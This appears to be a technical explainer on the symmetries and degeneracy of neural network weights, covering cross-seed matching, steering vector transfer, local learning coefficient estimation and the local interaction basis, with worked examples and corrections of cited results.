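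One result does not fit this account. Before any rotation, at least 98% of the autoencoder directions in the middle of the models had a match in another model with a cosine above 0.5, and in Pythia the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. If the streams differed by a random rotation, directions with the same meaning would have cosines near zero. The autoencoders may have started from the same random directions and stayed close to them, which could explain the matches. McCann instead concludes that matching directions are not enough to show that an autoencoder works on another model.

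### Why the weights still did not match

McCann also tried to match the weights of the bracket models. To make this easier, four of them used the first model's embedding and unembedding, which stayed fixed during training. For each pair of models, McCann searched from 32 starting points over the order of heads and neurons, rotations inside heads, neuron scales and a rotation of the residual stream. He aimed for a mean squared difference below 0.001 in every weight matrix. Although the models' outputs agreed closely, the worst matrix in each pair differed by 0.49 to 0.58, or by 0.26 to 0.30 after a further search over rotations.

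McCann attributes the failure to further freedom in the weights, since a layer can compute the same outputs in several ways. Unused parts of the network also contribute. In the first model, deleting either of two attention heads had almost no effect, although their weights were as large as those of useful heads. Training does not push such heads toward similar weights across seeds, so they add to the distance between the networks' weights.

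The search may also have failed to find the best rotation. When McCann searched for a rotation that would match weights and activations together, the resulting rotations were worse on both measures than the one found from weights alone. The weights-only rotation would therefore have scored better on the combined objective, so the optimizer had not found the best solution. McCann instead interprets the result as evidence that the best rotations for weights and activations are far apart.

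McCann fitted a separate rotation at each point in the residual stream, but the exact symmetry allows only one rotation for the whole model. Good fits at every layer therefore don't guarantee that any single rotation will match the weights.

### Moving a steering vector to another model

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behaviour. McCann built each one from the difference between a model's average activations on two kinds of text, then added it unchanged to other models.

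In the bracket models with a shared unembedding, a vector for nesting depth worked almost as well in models trained from other seeds as in its own. The unembedding uses the same direction for depth in all of them. A vector for suppressing "invalid sequence" signals needed about four times the strength in the other models. A third vector, meant to strengthen the signal for closing brackets, had no effect in its own model at low strength but lowered accuracy by 0.183 in the others.

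The Pythia models share no weights, and all three vectors, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, transferred badly between them. The vectors changed the outputs of other models 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the original. McCann calls these effects inverted, but the measure used, Kullback–Leibler divergence, gives only the size of a change in the predicted probabilities, so the result shows that the vectors disrupted the other models, not that they reversed the intended effect. McCann recommends rotating a vector before transferring it, but gives no measurements of steering after rotation.

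The same caution applies to a single training run. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia model, an autoencoder's explained variance fell from 0.91 to −0.86, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. An analyst who follows a direction through training should therefore refit it at each checkpoint.

### Deciding equivalence without a search

For one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, the invariants of Theiss and colleagues make a search unnecessary, but no comparable test exists for a deep transformer. In the matching example, the neurons that bend at x₁ = 0 total 1 in A and 0.25 × 4 = 1 in B. Those that bend at x₂ = 0 total 3 in A and 4 × 0.75 = 3 in B. The straight parts add up to ½x₁ + 1½x₂ in both. The networks are therefore equivalent, whatever the order or scale of their neurons.

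Many researchers compare networks through a similarity matrix instead, which contains the inner product of the hidden activations for every pair of inputs. Reordering or rotating the activations leaves it unchanged, but other changes that preserve the function can alter it. Take ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and add a third neuron, ReLU(2 − x), with an output weight of zero. The network still computes |x|:

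| Pair of inputs | Similarity with two neurons | Similarity with three neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 and −1 | 0 | 0 |

The most similar pair changes from 1 and 2 to 1 and −1 because of a neuron that has no effect on the output.

Theiss and colleagues prove that wider networks allow more variation of this kind, up to a limit that does not depend on the function. They compare a network's similarity matrix with a reference, such as one from brain recordings, by correlating the entries for pairs of different inputs. If no input is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed, networks that compute the same function can have correlations with the reference arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For ten inputs, 44 neurons beyond the minimum are enough to allow this. A high or low correlation therefore does not show whether two networks compute the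 same function.

Choosing the equivalent network with the smallest sum of squared weights can remove this ambiguity. Under conditions that Theiss and colleagues give, spare neurons in such a network contribute nothing, and all such minimum networks have the same similarity matrix at any sufficient width. Weight decay pushes training toward this minimum, but an analyst would have to check that a trained network had reached it.

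### What identical outputs imply about the last layer

Identical behaviour determines the last hidden layer up to a change of basis. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models whose last hidden vectors h and h* have the same width. The models multiply these vectors by readout matrices Λ and Λ* to produce scores. Suppose the scores agree on every input, so Λ*h* = Λh. If Λ* has full column rank, then h* equals a fixed matrix times h. That matrix is invertible if Λ also has full column rank and the vectors h span the whole space. When the readouts have biases, the hidden vectors may also differ by a constant shift.

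The proof does not depend on the earlier layers, so two models could reach their last layer by entirely different mechanisms and still match there. A match at the last layer is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism. A failed match may only mean that the analyst used too narrow a set of maps, since the theorem allows any invertible matrix and Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose outputs nearly agree, with an error that depends on the readout matrices.

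### Reading a failed match

When two networks don't match, the first thing to check is the search algorithm. An analyst can apply a random symmetry to a copy of one network and test whether the algorithm can undo it. If it can't, its failure to match a second training run isn't evidence that the two networks use different mechanisms. An algorithm that passes this test may still fail on separately trained networks, because an exact copy is easier to match. The search should also reach similar results from different starting points.

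If the search works, the networks' weights may differ in ways that it does not cover and that do not affect the outputs. Spare neurons, unused heads and pairs of GELU neurons that pass a value straight through can all cause such differences. The analyst can leave out parts whose removal has no effect, then compare what the remaining parts compute on the same inputs, including some unlike the training data. If those parts compute the same thing with different weights, the mismatch comes from how the weights encode the computation.

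Evidence that two networks use different mechanisms has to come from interventions. If they share a mechanism, deleting matched parts should have similar effects in both. In McCann's bracket models, the effects of deleting ten components in one model correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69 with the effects in the others. The models could divide the work differently, or the search for matching heads may have paired the wrong ones because it had not converged. Repeating the deletions with several good matches would help separate these explanations, as would testing inputs on which the proposed mechanisms would produce different outputs.

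## Measuring the freedom left in a trained network

Spare neurons, unused attention heads and switching points far from the data let a network's weights vary without changing its behaviour. No list of exact symmetries covers all of this freedom, but an analyst can still measure the total from how the trained network's loss changes as its weights vary.

### Curvature and rank

The usual starting point is the Hessian, the matrix H of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At a minimum the first derivatives are zero, so a small weight change δ raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. Each eigenvalue of H is the curvature along one direction, and an eigenvalue of zero suggests that the weights can move in that direction without changing the loss.

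Consider one ReLU neuron with positive input weight w and output weight a, trained on a single example that calls for an output of 1 at x = 1. The squared error (aw − 1)² is zero wherever aw = 1. At those points, with the weights in the order (w, a),

H = 2 × [[a², 1], [1, w²]].

One eigenvalue is 0, along the rescaling direction. The other is 2(a² + w²). It equals 4 when w = a = 1 but about 200 when w = 10 and a = 0.1, although both settings give the same function.

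Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this effect in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to argue against the idea that networks generalize well because training finds flat minima, where the curvature is low. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes the Hessian H to DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. They proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent setting of the weights where the largest eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In a deep network, if H has r nonzero eigenvalues and the smallest weight matrix has n weights, rescaling can push at least r − n eigenvalues past any bound at once.

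The rank of H (its number of nonzero eigenvalues) does not change, because D is invertible. In the example, the rank is 1 everywhere on the curve aw = 1, because the two weights affect the loss only through their product. For general smooth changes of the weights, the rank is invariant only at a minimum, because elsewhere the gradient adds a term that can change it.

In practice, computed eigenvalues are small rather than exactly zero, so the analyst has to choose a threshold, and rescaling the weights can change how many eigenvalues exceed it. If the loss were 0.0001(aw − 1)², the nonzero eigenvalue would be 0.0004 at w = a = 1 and 0.02 at w = 10, a = 0.1. With a threshold of 0.001, the analyst would count no directions in the first setting and one in the second.

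A zero eigenvalue does not guarantee freedom either. The loss w⁴ has no curvature at w = 0, but 0 is its only minimum. The rank therefore gives only a lower limit on how many parameters matter.

### Counting by volume

Singular learning theory measures volume instead of curvature. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. If the loss rises as w² in some direction, the settings within ε satisfy |w| < √ε, so their width shrinks in proportion to ε^(1/2). With d such directions the volume shrinks as ε^(d/2). A completely free direction keeps its full width and adds nothing to the exponent. In general, for small ε,

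V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where C is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and 2λ acts as a parameter count, because d ordinary parameters give λ = d/2. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, who introduced the local version, also describe it in terms of information: λ is the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the permitted error halves.

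The definition has to be restricted to settings near one minimum, because Dinh and colleagues show that the low-loss region of a ReLU network has infinite volume. In the one-neuron example, the settings with loss within ε of the minimum form a strip around the curve aw = 1. Between w = 1/B and w = B the strip has area 4√ε ln B, which grows without limit as B increases. But for any fixed B the area is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½ and 2λ = 1.

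Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables leaves the LLC unchanged, so all settings on an orbit have the same LLC, even if their curvatures differ. Settings elsewhere in the same fibre can have a different LLC, because the LLC depends on the particular solution and not only on the function. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) and 2ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(−x) compute the same function, but their functional dimensions are 1 and 2, and their LLCs are ½ and 1 on data with both positive and negative x.

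### Three worked losses

It helps to define the exponent at a finite tolerance as well, as the slope of log V against log ε:

λ(ε) = d log V / d log ε.

The LLC is the limit of λ(ε) as ε goes to zero. In the examples below, each weight can range from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model has three weights and its loss is w₁². Only w₁ affects the loss, so the other two weights are free and the minima form a flat plane. The volume where the loss is at most ε is 2√ε × 2 × 2 = 8√ε, so λ = ½.

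If the two-weight model abx has to output zero at x = 1, its loss is a²b², and the settings with zero loss form a cross along the two axes. From the centre, changing either weight alone keeps the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. The area where the loss is within ε of zero is 4√ε(1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). The logarithm grows more slowly than any power, so λ = ½ and the parameter count, 2λ, is 1. All second derivatives are zero at the centre, so the Hessian has rank 0 there, which wrongly suggests that neither weight matters. The logarithm also slows convergence, and 2λ(ε) is still only 0.82 at a tolerance of 0.0001.

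**A weak slope.** In the loss c²w² + w⁴, with c small, the quadratic term matters only very close to the minimum. The two terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is 2c⁴, so the behaviour changes at a tolerance of order c⁴. Well above it, the quartic term sets the width, V ≈ 2ε^(1/4), and λ(ε) ≈ ¼. Well below it, V ≈ 2√ε/c and λ(ε) ≈ ½. For c = 0.1, c⁴ is 0.0001, and the exact values are:

| Tolerance ε | λ(ε) | Parameter count 2λ(ε) |
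|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 0.0002 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Bushnaq and colleagues introduced this example but misprinted the crossover as c^(1/4) and the width at small tolerances as 2√ε/c². Their crossover would be 0.56 here, so λ(ε) would be close to ½ at a tolerance of 0.01, but it is 0.26.

### Why the training loss is a poor yardstick

An LLC based on the training loss treats weight changes as freedom even when they change the network's function, provided the average loss stays the same. It is also defined only at a minimum, and developers often stop training before reaching one. The behavioural loss avoids both problems by measuring the squared difference between a network's outputs and those produced by the original weights. It is zero at the original weights, so they are always a minimum. For language models, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest replacing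 the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predicted probabilities.

Bushnaq and colleagues also state that the behavioural loss has an LLC at least as high as the training loss. This inequality can fail if the network cannot reach its target. Suppose the output is w² and the target is −1. The training loss, (w² + 1)², grows like 2w² near its minimum at w = 0, so its LLC is ½. The behavioural loss is w⁴, so its LLC is ¼.

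A separate difficulty is that the limit of zero tolerance makes the LLC ignore curvature, as Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. The loss aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, so a parameter with a negligible effect counts as much as an essential one. Trained networks contain many leftover parts with weak effects. In a transformer trained on modular addition, for example, deleting certain parts improves the loss. Two such networks might implement the same algorithm and differ only in these leftover parts.

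Bushnaq and colleagues therefore keep the tolerance finite. They define the effective parameter count as

N_eff(ε) = 2λ_B(ε),

where λ_B(ε) is the exponent of the behavioural loss at tolerance ε. They conjecture that a description of the network with no redundancy, accurate up to noise of size ε, would need N_eff(ε) numbers. How to choose ε remains an open problem. One suggestion is to use the variation between networks trained from different seeds, so that the count ignores differences that retraining would produce anyway.

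For GPT-2 small, a count well below the nearly 99% of the weights that the exact symmetries leave would be evidence of further degeneracy.

### How a layer loses parameters

Bushnaq and colleagues derive three sources of degeneracy from the structure of a layer, but don't claim that the list is complete. Let f(x) be the layer's d activations on input x, and let W be the weights into the next layer, whose d′ neurons receive the pre-activations p = Wf(x). An extra activation that always equals 1 accounts for the biases. Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to p. A small change ΔW in the weights alters the outputs by about J(x)ΔW f(x). The behavioural loss has no curvature along ΔW exactly when this product is zero for every example in the dataset.

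**Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose some fixed linear combination of the activations, cᵀf(x), is zero on all the data. Then adding vcᵀ to W, for any vector v, leaves Wf(x) unchanged on that data. Since v has d′ entries, each such dependence gives d′ directions in which W can change by any amount. If 768 activations spanned only 700 dimensions and fed 3,072 neurons, W would have 68 × 3,072 = 208,896 free directions.

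Exact dependences between activations are unlikely in real networks, so the measured freedom depends on the tolerance ε, the largest change in behavioural loss allowed. If the activations typically vary by s along some direction, changing the weight on that direction by t changes the next layer by about ts and the behavioural loss by something of order t²s². The weight can therefore move by about √ε/s. With ε = 0.0001, a weight is effectively free if the activations along its direction typically vary by less than 0.01, because it can then move by more than about 1.

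**Linearly dependent Jacobians.** Suppose a direction u in the pre-activations has no first-order effect on the outputs, so J(x)u = 0 on all the data. Adding ubᵀ to W, for any vector b, then changes the pre-activations only along u, which gives d zero eigenvalues. For example, if a ReLU neuron is off on every example, its input weights are free within some range. But higher-order terms can remove this freedom. GELU has its minimum near −0.75, so a GELU neuron whose pre-activation always equals that value has no first-order effect, although moving the pre-activation either way still changes the output slightly. The behavioural loss rises with the fourth power of the change, so this direction counts as half a parameter rather than zero.

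The two kinds of dependence overlap because a change of the form ucᵀ belongs to both. With k dependences among the activations and j among the Jacobians, together they give a weight matrix kd′ + jd − kj zero eigenvalues.

**Neurons that fire on the same data.** Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons synchronized if they are on for exactly the same examples. A block of n synchronized neurons acts as a linear layer on the examples that turn it on, and outputs zero on the rest. Multiplying its input weights by an invertible n × n matrix C and its output weights by C⁻¹ therefore leaves the network's outputs on the data unchanged, as long as the neurons still turn on and off together. They do if C has no negative entries, because it then keeps positive pre-activations positive and negative ones negative. This gives n² free directions, of which n are the ordinary rescalings. A layer of 100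 neurons has 100 free directions of this kind if all the firing patterns differ, 1,000 if the neurons form ten blocks of ten, and 10,000 if they all fire together. If a block's pre-activations span only s dimensions, the block adds only s² to the freedom already counted under dependent activations.

Take inputs x₁ and x₂ that always have the same sign in the data, and compare

3ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) and 3ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂).

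Both networks output 7 at (1, 2) and 0 at (−1, −2). The first neuron depends on one input in the first network and on both inputs in the second. No exact symmetry of a ReLU layer could mix neurons in this way.

Attention heads have a similar freedom, which depends on their attention patterns rather than firing patterns. If two heads attend identically throughout the data, the analyst can stack their value matrices into one matrix with 2d_h rows, multiply it by any invertible 2d_h × 2d_h matrix, and adjust the output matrices to cancel the change. If the value matrices have full rank, this gives 4d_h² dimensions of freedom, twice the 2d_h² that two heads have in any transformer. For heads of width 64, the extra freedom is 8,192 dimensions per pair.

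### What happens outside the data

All these freedoms can disappear on new inputs. For example, the two networks above output 3 and 0 at (1, −1). An analyst who treats them as the same network is claiming only that they behave the same way on the dataset. Someone who wants to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations may need to distinguish them.

Bushnaq and colleagues reply that weight decay determines the weights in many such cases during training. Suppose two activations are always equal in the data, and the next neuron needs weights on them that add up to 2. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) work equally well, but their squares add up to 4, 2 and 34, so weight decay favours (1, 1). If a new input produces activations of 3 and 1, these weights add the two activations and ignore the difference between them, which was always zero in training. Rotating the activation coordinates does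 not change the penalty, so weight decay pushes the weights along any unused direction towards zero.

The reply works well for dependent activations, but less well for synchronized neurons. In the example with two inputs, the balanced version of 3ReLU(x₁) + 2ReLU(x₂) has squared weights that add up to 10. A single neuron computing ReLU(3x₁ + 2x₂) matches it on all the data, with squared weights that add up to as little as 7.2. At (1, −1) this neuron outputs 1, unlike either of the earlier networks. Weight decay chooses among the solutions that fit the data, but the choice reflects the penalty, not evidence about what the output should be.

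### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead draw random weights near the trained ones, θ*, with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(θ) − (γ/2)‖θ − θ*‖²).

The product of the sample size n and an inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws favour low loss. The localization strength γ keeps them near θ*. The estimate is nβ times the average increase in loss from θ* to the draws.

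A single direction shows why this works. If the loss rises as ½μu² and γ is negligible, u has a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ). The average loss is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any curvature μ. The same calculation gives ¼ for a quartic direction and 0 for a free one. These values match the contributions required by the volume definition.

The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights down the gradient of the loss on a small batch, pulls them back towards θ*, and adds random noise. A step takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 GPU hours to estimate the LLC at all the checkpoints of a 3-million-parameter language model.

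The estimate is sensitive to the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ reduces bias by keeping the draws closer to θ*, but makes the estimate noisier because the sampler moves less. If nβ is too small, the sampler may move into another basin. Hoogland and colleagues list further failures: the estimate can explode if the gradient term is too large, fail to settle if the steps are too small, or become meaningless if weak localization lets the sampler reach a better solution.

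Localization also affects what the estimate counts. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, show that a direction with curvature μ contributes

½ × nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

Directions with curvature far above γ/(nβ) count fully, and those far below it hardly count. The estimate is therefore a soft count at a finite tolerance, and it can change under rescaling even though the LLC cannot. If nβ = γ, the one-neuron example contributes about 0.40 at w = a = 1 and 0.50 after rescaling to w = 10. Lau and colleagues report an experiment that confirmed invariance under rescaling, so the effect may be small with good settings. An analyst can easily check this by repeating the estimate on a rescaled copy of the network.

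### How accurate the estimates are

The best test of LLC estimates uses networks whose LLC mathematicians can calculate. Deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no nonlinearity, are the largest such class. Lau and colleagues obtained accurate estimates for these networks with up to 100 million parameters, including at solutions found by training. *From Global to Local* later compared samplers on deep linear networks and found that those that adapt the step size to each weight did best. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this type on transformer language models.

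Estimates of λ have fallen short in smaller tests. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks whose two matrices multiply to a 100 × 100 matrix of rank r. Theory gives λ = 100r − 0.5r². The fitted curve had the terms 87.3r − 0.429r², so it had the right shape, but both coefficients were about 13% to 14% too small.

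The estimates for polynomials were also too low. A polynomial of degree k has k + 1 coefficients, and its values determine all of them, so the LLC should be (k + 1)/2. Lakkapragada restricted the inputs to between −1 and 1 or to narrower ranges, and narrower ranges gave lower estimates. A more likely reason than the one Lakkapragada gives is finite tolerance. At x = 0.5, x²⁰ is about one millionth, so its coefficient can change a lot with little effect on the loss. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different coefficients can give the same function on a limited range, which is impossible because two different polynomials cannot agree on a whole interval. From degree 500 upwards, the 500 training points were also too few to determine the coefficients.

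The true LLC is unknown for most networks, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar models and giving little weight to any single estimate. In ResNet18, an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and higher test accuracy, even though most of the runs had reached a training loss of zero.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead measures the local volume at a fixed cutoff, using KL divergence in place of the training loss. This method needs only a few samples, works far from a minimum and does not require a localization term. It is also closer to what an effective parameter count is meant to measure.

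### Does the LLC follow circuits?

If a new mechanism ties down more weights, the LLC should rise when the mechanism forms. Hoogland and colleagues looked for this in two small transformers, one trained on text and one on linear regression problems. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated LLC briefly levelled off, then used other measurements to find out what had changed. The language model had two attention layers and no neuron layers:

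| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | It began to use token positions and learned common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed, while the LLC fell |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, formed |
| After 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change |

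The regression model also had five stages, and the researchers again found no significant change in the last one. In two of the stages, the LLC fell sharply as many weights in the final normalization went to zero, which made the output insensitive to many other weights. Hessian statistics did not show these stage boundaries clearly. The evidence is still a correlation in two small models. The journal version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), replaced "Drives" in the title with "and", and the researchers call the evidence suggestive in its abstract.

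A test posted on a forum in May 2026 gave a less favourable result. The experimenter trained a one-hidden-layer ReLU network to compress several features into two dimensions, using 20 seeds. In about a quarter of the runs, the effective rank of the weights jumped cleanly from about 1.8 to 2. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at random points, but the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700. With less sparse data, the network represented only two features and its effective rank did not jump, yet its LLC drifted about three times as much.

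This is one informal study of a toy model, so it provides little evidence about how often the LLC is misleading in transformers. The threefold difference is also between two data distributions, and less sparse data can raise the overall scale of the loss, which by itself affects a finite estimate. The result shows that the LLC can change a lot when no circuit is forming, so such a change alone isn't evidence of a new mechanism. It does not contradict Hoogland and colleagues, who checked each stage with separate measurements.

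Ji and colleagues ran a much larger test on Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, at 154 training checkpoints. The task was to choose the right closing bracket. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components among the model's 144 attention heads and neuron layers. They then measured how tightly the predictions constrained each component's weights, using KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions.

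Standard SGLD was unsuitable for this measurement because it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the predictions. Localization strong enough to prevent this made the draws almost independent of the loss. Ji and colleagues instead used small displacements that preserved the predictions, and calculated the curvatures directly. The curvatures had no gap between large and small values, so the number of constrained directions kept rising as the curvature threshold fell. Lowering the threshold a hundredfold between two settings raised the count about sixteenfold. This model therefore has no single effective parameter count, because the count depends on the tolerance.

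The count tracked changes in the circuit poorly. Ji and colleagues correlated changes in the count between checkpoints with changes in the effect of deleting each component, controlling for training step, overall loss and weight scale. The median correlation was 0.47 outside the circuit but only 0.09 inside it. They explain that a circuit component grows by strengthening its effect along directions that the data already constrain. For example, if the output is sθ and θ = 1, the data constrain one direction whether s is small or large, but setting θ to zero changes the output by s.

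The sum of the curvatures does respond to such growth, and its median correlation with the deletion effects was 0.51. But pairing each component's sum with the typical deletion effect of all components gave 0.50, so most of the correlation came from a trend across the whole model. The sum also depends on the scale of the weights, as the one-neuron example shows. Ji and colleagues measured each matrix in units of its typical entry, which cancels a factor common to the whole matrix but not a separate factor for each neuron.

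Ji and colleagues got better results with a third quantity, the curvature of the loss as a component's whole output is scaled slightly up and down. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the deletion effect, and no rescaling or change of basis inside the component can alter the curvature. But deletion is an extreme case of scaling the output down, so part of the agreement follows from how the two quantities are defined. The curvature also measures how much the model relies on a component rather than how many of its weights are free.

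## Removing unused parameters from the explanation

Bushnaq and colleagues propose removing a network's free parameters from its description. This goes further than estimating how much freedom the weights have, which does not show what an explanation could leave out. They expect the remaining description to be easier to read, because weights that do not affect the output obscure the structure of those that do. One sign of success would be sparser interactions, with each variable in a layer depending on fewer variables in the layer before.

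### Turning freedom into zeros

The argument turns free directions in the weights into zero weights. It applies to linearly dependent activations and to ReLU neurons that fire on the same data.

Suppose f₃ = f₁ + f₂ on all the data, and a neuron in the next layer receives 2f₁ + 3f₂ + 4f₃. Substituting for f₃ gives 6f₁ + 7f₂, so the third weight becomes zero and the neuron's input stays the same on the data. The same substitution works for every neuron in that layer, so one dependence produces one zero weight and one free direction per neuron.

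This step is sound, but its result is not unique. Substituting for f₁ instead gives f₂ + 6f₃. A reader would conclude from the first version that the neuron ignores f₃, and from the second that it ignores f₁. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the final set of interactions as invariant, but this requires a fixed rule for choosing which activation to drop.

The step for synchronised neurons has a more serious problem. A matrix C that mixes a block of n such neurons is guaranteed to pass through ReLU only if it has no negative entries. In the sparsity argument, Bushnaq and colleagues choose C to be the inverse of the block's input weights W. This turns those weights into the identity matrix, which has n² − n zeros, but the inverse of W can have negative entries.

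Take two neurons with weights W = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], whose inverse is C = ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], and let the data be (3, −1) and (−3, 1). The inputs to ReLU are (5, 1) and (−5, −1), so the neurons are synchronised. The argument needs the last two columns to agree:

| Input x | C ReLU(Wx) | ReLU(CWx) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The step works for some weights. For example, if the block is [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], its inverse has only positive entries. But synchronisation alone does not guarantee this.

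One can repair the argument by replacing the ReLUs with a single switch r(x), equal to 1 when the block is on and 0 when it is off. The block then computes r(x)Wx, and because r(x) is a single number, it commutes with every matrix C. In the example, the new variables are r(x)x₁ and r(x)x₂. Although each multiplies only one input by the switch, both depend on x₁ and x₂, because the block is on when 2x₁ + x₂ is positive. A complete description therefore has to include the weights that set the switch. For a block of n neurons with n inputs, this adds about n weights and replaces n² − n others with zeros, which saves nothing for two neurons but about 80 weights for ten.

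### Why modules might have more freedom

An explanation would also be easier to read if the network consisted of modules, parts whose variables interact mainly with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such networks should tend to be more degenerate. Singular learning theory predicts that training favours degenerate solutions. If both claims hold, training should also favour modular networks.

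When two modules have separate inputs and outputs, and the weights connecting them stay at zero, the behavioural loss is the sum of one term per module. Moving along a free direction in one module cannot remove freedom in the other, so the total number of free directions is the sum of the numbers in each module. In a connected network, free directions can interfere. For example, in the function abx at a = b = 0, either weight can change alone without affecting the output, but once one is nonzero, changing the other does affect it.

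Now let the second module read some variables from the first. A weight change inside the first module is guaranteed not to interfere with the second only if it leaves those variables unchanged. Each shared variable therefore acts as a constraint that removes some free directions. Its cost depends on the connecting weight w and the tolerance ε. For w between √ε and 1, the cost relative to a connection of weight 1 is

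1 − 2 log w / log ε.

If a connection of weight w counts as log(w/√ε), then with ε = 0.0001, a weight of 0.1 counts half as much as a weight of 1, and a weight of 0.01 counts as zero. This suggests looking for modules by dividing the network so that the sum of these values over the connections between parts is as small as possible.

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation holds the weights between modules fixed, so it leaves out any free directions that change them. They also note that their formula for lost free directions assumes that the constraints are independent and that each would remove the same number of directions at full strength. Real tasks may also have many more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with low loss. They claim only that modularity goes with a lower effective parameter count, all else being equal.

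All else may not be equal, partly because parts of a network can share computations. Suppose two parts need the same ReLU neuron with 100 input weights. Using a separate copy in each part constrains about 200 parameters, while sharing one neuron constrains about 100, so the connected network has fewer constrained parameters.

### The interaction basis

Bushnaq and colleagues also designed a practical method, the interaction basis, which deals with dependent activations and dependent Jacobians but not with synchronised neurons. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, developed and tested a version that measures each layer's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. At the last layer, it only centres the activations and rotates them to their principal components, the perpendicular directions along which they vary without correlation. It then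 works backwards through the network:

1. **Centre and whiten.** Subtract each activation's mean and rotate to the principal components. Drop directions with almost no variance and scale the others to a variance of 1.
2. **Measure the effect on the next layer.** On every example, calculate the matrix J of derivatives of the next layer's new features with respect to the whitened activations. Average JᵀJ over the data to get a matrix M.
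3. **Rotate and scale.** Rotate to the eigenvectors of M, drop those with eigenvalues near zero, and multiply each remaining feature by the square root of its eigenvalue.

As a formula, the new features are

f̂ = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H f.

H subtracts the mean, U and D contain the principal directions and their variances, and V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of M. The symbol ⁺ means inverting the nonzero entries and leaving the zeros unchanged.

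For example, let activations a and b be uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and let the next layer use only y = 0.01a + 5b. Principal component analysis (PCA) ranks a first because its variance is 10,000 times that of b. After whitening, y = 0.1ã + 0.5b̃, so b contributes 25 times as much variance to y as a does. M has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the method keeps one feature, y.

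The new features stay the same, except for their signs, if we apply an invertible matrix to the activations and undo it in the next weights. This is because whitening reduces any such change to a rotation, and the eigenvectors of M rotate with it. When M has equal eigenvalues, the features are ambiguous in the same way as when singular values are equal. The cutoff for "almost no variance" can also break the invariance, because stretching a coordinate can move its variance above the cutoff.

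The derivation assumes that one can average activations and Jacobians separately and treat each layer's weights in isolation. The method also finds at most as many features as the layer has dimensions, so it cannot separate concepts stored in superposition.

### Results on toy models and language models

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the local interaction basis with PCA. They estimated how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact, then removed the weakest interactions until performance fell below a set limit.

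| Model | Interactions compared with PCA | Features compared with PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, 5 seeds | Sparser across attention in all 5 seeds, across the neuron layer in 3 | No consistent gain in interpretability |
| CIFAR-10 classifier, 5 seeds | Sparser in every layer and seed | One direction separates animals from vehicles |
| TinyStories-1M | Sparser across attention and neuron layers | No more interpretable |
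| GPT-2 small | Slightly sparser in some layers, with noisy results | No more interpretable |

The modular addition model was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 113. Such models use waves of different frequencies, so a clear feature should contain a single frequency. On this measure, the new basis had an advantage over PCA in only one of the five seeds. It was better at leaving out features that vary but have no later effect. Across all seeds, the middle layer had about 14 such features with PCA and 3 with the new basis. An algorithm for finding modules separated the main frequencies in one hand-picked model, but not reliably in the others.

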